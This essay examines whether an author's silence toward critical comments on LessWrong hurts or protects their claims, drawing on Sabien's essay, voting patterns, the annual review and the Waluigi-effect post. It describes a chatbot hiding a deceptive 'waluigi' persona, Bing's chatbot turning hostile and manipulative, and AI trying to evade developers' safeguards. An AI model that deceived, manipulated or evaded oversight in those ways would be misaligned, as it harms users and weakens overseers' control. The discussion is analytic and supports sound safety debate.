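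On LessWrong, Karl's comment at least appears on the same page as Ruth's post. After seeing an earlier version of the economists' study, the editor of the *American Economic Review* told them that the original paper's web page would link to each new comment.

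## How silence affects what forum readers believe

Karl's comment below Ruth's LessWrong post has no reply from her. Some forum users think readers take such silence as an admission of defeat, which hurts the author. But silence could also protect her claim, because the post keeps its karma and links while few people see the objection.

### What onlookers make of it

Duncan Sabien argued for the first view in *Obligated to Respond* (September 2025). He agrees that authors are free to ignore a comment, and that they often forget this. But he thinks that if somebody challenges a claim and its author doesn't answer, many onlookers will conclude that the author is wrong, weak or intimidated. He guesses that if a hundred people glance at the exchange, ten, twenty or thirty of them will read something into the silence.

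This means a bad objection takes little effort to write but can burden the author. In Sabien's example, the critic spends ten seconds on it, and the author can either spend ten minutes refuting it or ignore it and lose 10% of their credibility with the crowd. Refuting the objection therefore takes 60 times as long as writing it. That ratio is twelve times Habryka's estimate, although Sabien was describing someone who makes things up and Habryka was describing the usual critical comment.

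Silence can also change what readers think a post claimed. Sabien describes commenters who mistake one claim for another and reply to the wrong one. If the author doesn't correct them, people who skim the post and then read the comments may believe it was about the other claim. Suppose Karl had attacked Ruth for saying that her detector catches honest mistakes as well as lies, which she never said. If she hadn't replied, some readers would remember her post as making that claim and failing to support it.

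Sabien sometimes thinks an author ought to answer him and should lose some standing otherwise, so he doesn't want critics to stop. But he wants them to admit that they are creating this pressure, or to relieve it, for example by telling the author to feel free to skip a question that would take too long.

Several readers of the essay said it didn't describe them. One said they would evaluate the post and the objection on their own, and that they seldom answered comments and hadn't seen anything bad come of it. Another said they often judged people for responding angrily but almost never for not responding. A third agreed, and said they sometimes judged people for replying to comments they should have ignored.

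Another commenter thought such readers were probably a minority. That is hard to reconcile with Sabien's guess that 70 to 90 percent of onlookers draw no conclusion. Both could be right if most people sometimes hold silence against an author, but only a few do so in any one thread.

The most useful reply came from a reader who rarely noticed judging people for not responding, but did judge them for making mistakes, and thought a mistake was more likely when someone hadn't answered a criticism. In 2020, Habryka thought he agreed with much the same position. Some of the people who said they never judge anyone for silence may also see it as a sign of a mistake, since they were describing their opinion of the author and may still doubt the claim.

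The expectation that authors will reply can also keep readers from seeing some objections. One commenter argued that because this expectation makes authors uncomfortable, critics who aren't sure their point is useful don't post it, and some of those points would have been right. The commenter suggested that authors deliberately ignore the norm to weaken it, but admitted that readers who believe in it would still disapprove of an author who did so.

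All of this evidence, including Sabien's figure of ten to thirty, consists of reports of impressions. The reports come from people who comment on essays about commenting, a small minority of the site's visitors.

### Scores and the last word

One person in Sabien's thread thought the effect was visible in the voting. They had noticed that a controversial post sometimes gets upvotes at first, then its score rises and falls depending on the comments and who had the last word. They concluded that many onlookers let the author and the critic think for them. When an objection is highly upvoted, people come to believe it deserves a response, though they won't necessarily read the response.

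A post's score could swing after an unanswered objection for reasons other than the author's silence. Suppose 30 of Ruth's regular readers upvote her post before Karl comments with an objection, which she doesn't answer. Over the next week, 20 strangers upvote the post and 35 downvote it. If every vote counts for one point, her score falls from 30 to 15. Karl may have been right, in which case the strangers were responding to his argument and would have done so even if Ruth had replied. Or they may have disliked the post before they reached the comments.

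To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to record the scores of many posts at intervals, because a final score doesn't show earlier swings. They could then compare posts where the author spoke last with posts where a critic did. But authors may be more likely to speak last when they have the better argument, which would bias the comparison.

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka remarks that few people vote deep in a thread, but he was writing about threads that involved one commenter, Achmiz. Votes on LessWrong are anonymous even to administrators, who look at them only when they suspect abuse such as mass downvoting. His remark is therefore best treated as an experienced moderator's impression. If it is accurate, the scores of late replies are very weak evidence of what most readers believe, and losing points there doesn't show that the wider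 audience has turned against an author.

### How an experiment could settle it

Neither Sabien nor anyone who answered him cites a controlled study of forum readers. Jin and colleagues found that people were too trusting of silence, whereas Sabien expects onlookers to be too suspicious of it. However, replying took no effort in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The poll about takeoff speeds measured the effect of an answer, not of silence.

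Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment on a forum by showing everyone the same post and the same unanswered objection, but telling half the readers that the objection was an hour old and the other half that it was a year old. Readers wouldn't expect an author to reply within an hour, so if the second group trusted the post less, the most likely reason would be the year of silence. Comparing a post that has an objection with one that has none wouldn't isolate the effect of silence, because the objection itself should lower readers' trust.

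Suppose Sabien is right that about 20 in 100 readers count silence against the claim, and that each of them lowers their estimate of the claim's probability by 25 percentage points. The average estimate across all readers would then fall by only five points. If readers' estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, the researchers would need around 400 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those 800 people are about a fifth of the 4,000 who log in to LessWrong in a typical week. The dozen commenters who described their own habits in a thread were too few to settle the question.

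### An objection that stayed in the comments

The second account, in which silence protects a claim, is easier to check because later authors' citations are on record. A good example is Cleo Nardo's 2023 post on the "Waluigi effect", named after the Nintendo character who is Luigi's villainous counterpart. Nardo claimed that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite behavior. One reason was that chatbots learn from stories, and stories with a hero usually have a villain. Another was that once a character has been described in detail, describing its opposite takes little additional information.

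The idea spread quickly for a forum post. One commenter pointed out that it had reached the "Did you know" section of Wikipedia's front page.

Nardo also made the stronger claim that a chatbot will turn bad if the conversation goes on long enough. On this view, a chatbot that has behaved well could be continuing the story of a sincerely helpful character (a "luigi") or of one who is only pretending (a "waluigi"). A pretender can reveal itself at any moment, but good behavior can never rule one out, because a pretender can do anything a sincere character does.

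A critic answered that good behavior still counts as evidence, and another reader gave an example. Suppose a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi. After ten As, the probability of a waluigi is 1 in 1,025, and it falls further with each additional A. The chance of ever seeing a B is therefore at most 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

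Someone then partly defended Nardo's claim by pointing out that a chatbot can consider only a limited amount of recent text. If it could consider only its last ten outputs, the probability of a waluigi would never fall below 1 in 1,025, and a B would appear about once in 2,050 outputs. If a waluigi always outputs B once it has revealed itself, the chatbot would then keep outputting B, and the chance of this happening within 10,000 outputs is over 99%. With a memory of 100 outputs, however, the change would be so improbable that nobody would ever see it. Nardo agreed with the critic that the change wasn't inevitable and admitted being too dramatic in the post.

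A different commenter thought there was only weak evidence for Nardo's main claim, that training a chatbot to behave well makes bad behavior easier to elicit. Nardo had relied on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had become rude and hostile to some users. The commenter thought Microsoft might have trained it badly, and that ChatGPT's training seemed to have made it harder to manipulate. They also thought Nardo hadn't separated the effect from more capable models' ability to understand stranger requests. This objection is substantive because without the Bing example, Nardo's case rests mostly on an argument about stories. Nardo doesn't seem to have replied to it.

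So the post drew one objection that its author conceded and one that apparently went unanswered. Three later works show what happened to them.

*thoughts on the waluigi effect*, another forum post, lists the stronger claim as one of Nardo's and sets it aside without mentioning the concession. Its author raises doubts of their own, for example that many properties have no exact opposite, and that a model that already knows what kindness is shouldn't become easier to make unkind just because somebody asks it to be kind. But the author accepts the Bing chatbot as evidence that training can make the bad character more competent, and doesn't mention that a commenter had disputed that example.

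*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) cites Nardo for the possibility that training a model not to manipulate people could make it easier to prompt into doing so, then adds that it "remains unclear to what extent this effect exists". Readers get a fair warning, but they don't learn the reasons for doubt or that anyone had discussed them under Nardo's post.

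Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the effect as something that needs a mathematical explanation. (Ngo is the researcher who debated Dai in 2020.) They model a chatbot as a combination of smaller agents, each with its own probabilities for what to output. They prove that, in this model, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only strengthening the helpful one. The proof doesn't show whether trained chatbots really are easier to turn bad, which is what the commenter had asked. Answering that would take an experiment, such as comparing models before and after training.

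None of these works mentions the comments when introducing the effect. This fits the second account, but it doesn't show that Nardo's silence protected the claim, because the works omit the conceded objection there as well as the unanswered one. Readers probably missed both because they appeared below the post. Studies of journals have similarly found that published criticism seldom changes how often other researchers cite a paper. But three works are a small sample, and the doubt in the paper on persuasion may have come from someone who had read the thread.

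The two accounts are compatible because they describe different readers. Suppose 1,000 people read Ruth's post and 150 of them also read Karl's comment. If 20% of those 150 trust the claim less because she didn't reply, that is 30 people. Ruth may notice the change in the thread, where it affects one reader in five, but her silence doesn't change what 97% of all her readers think. Those readers would include a developer who learned of the detector from a citation and read only the post.

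A reader who notices silence may also give the author the benefit of the doubt. For example, one reader held back from believing in a gradual takeoff because many people still disagreed.

### The annual review

LessWrong has one regular procedure that could bring an old objection back to readers' attention. Every winter, users reassess posts that are one to two years old, which LessWrong describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". For two weeks, users nominate posts by voting for them, and posts with at least two positive votes move on. Users then have four weeks to write reviews, which are special comments evaluating a post. Posts with at least one review go to a two-week final vote, and voters must at least skim the reviews before they finish.

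Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10, and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give a 9 to at most eleven posts.

The LessWrong Review depends on volunteers. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, the team asked each user to spend about 30 minutes on nominations and then write two short reviews and three more informative ones. The first review covered 1,500 posts, and by 2021 the number had risen to 4,250, far more than anyone could examine closely.

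RobertM announced the December 2025 review round in *Are we full of bullshit?*, arguing that the forum needs a way to check whether posts still make sense after the excitement has worn off. A commenter explained that a critical review with at least 10 karma appears whenever the site features the post it criticizes as a winner. The commenter advised critics to put their main argument in the first sentence, because people skimming the page see only one line.

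At least one objection now appears where people who never open the comments can see it. A leading post in the previous round was about "AI control", which means limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is trying to get around its developers' safeguards. Someone called John disagreed with the post, and his "countertake" is now shown on the page that lists the best posts.

John's criticism got there because it was a review. Karl's old comment wouldn't get there unless he or somebody else turned it into a review. The review process can also draw attention to a dispute without settling it, as happened with Barnett's post on whether alignment has turned out easier than MIRI expected. The rules don't require authors to answer reviews.

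Critics also have a reason to keep quiet. A nominated post can't reach the final vote without a review. If Ruth's nominated post has none and Karl thinks it undeserving, he may not want to write a critical review, because that would put the post in the final vote. He could wait for somebody else to write a favorable review first, but he would have to keep checking. A user suggested letting people mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count toward the requirement. Someone replied that any review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

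Another commenter complained that the review process looks for good posts but doesn't try to find false ones. They imagined an "anti-review" of popular posts that turned out to be wrong. Someone else thought the existing review did this well enough, because readers can look for posts that had high karma at first but did poorly in the review. But a post can also do poorly because people forgot it, so a poor result, like an author's silence, may not mean the post was wrong.

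The review may come too late. A moderator once wrote that the review was the right time to examine posts closely and was sad that Achmiz seldom took part. Achmiz replied that considering so many posts at once overwhelmed him, and that basic mistakes need correcting immediately, before other people build on them. He compared this to software design, where tests on an early prototype can still change the design but tests on the finished product mostly lead to small fixes.

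*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* cited Nardo's post in April 2024, eight months before the post first became eligible for review. Critics had already raised both objections in the comments by April, as Achmiz would have wanted, but an early objection helps later authors only if they read the comments.
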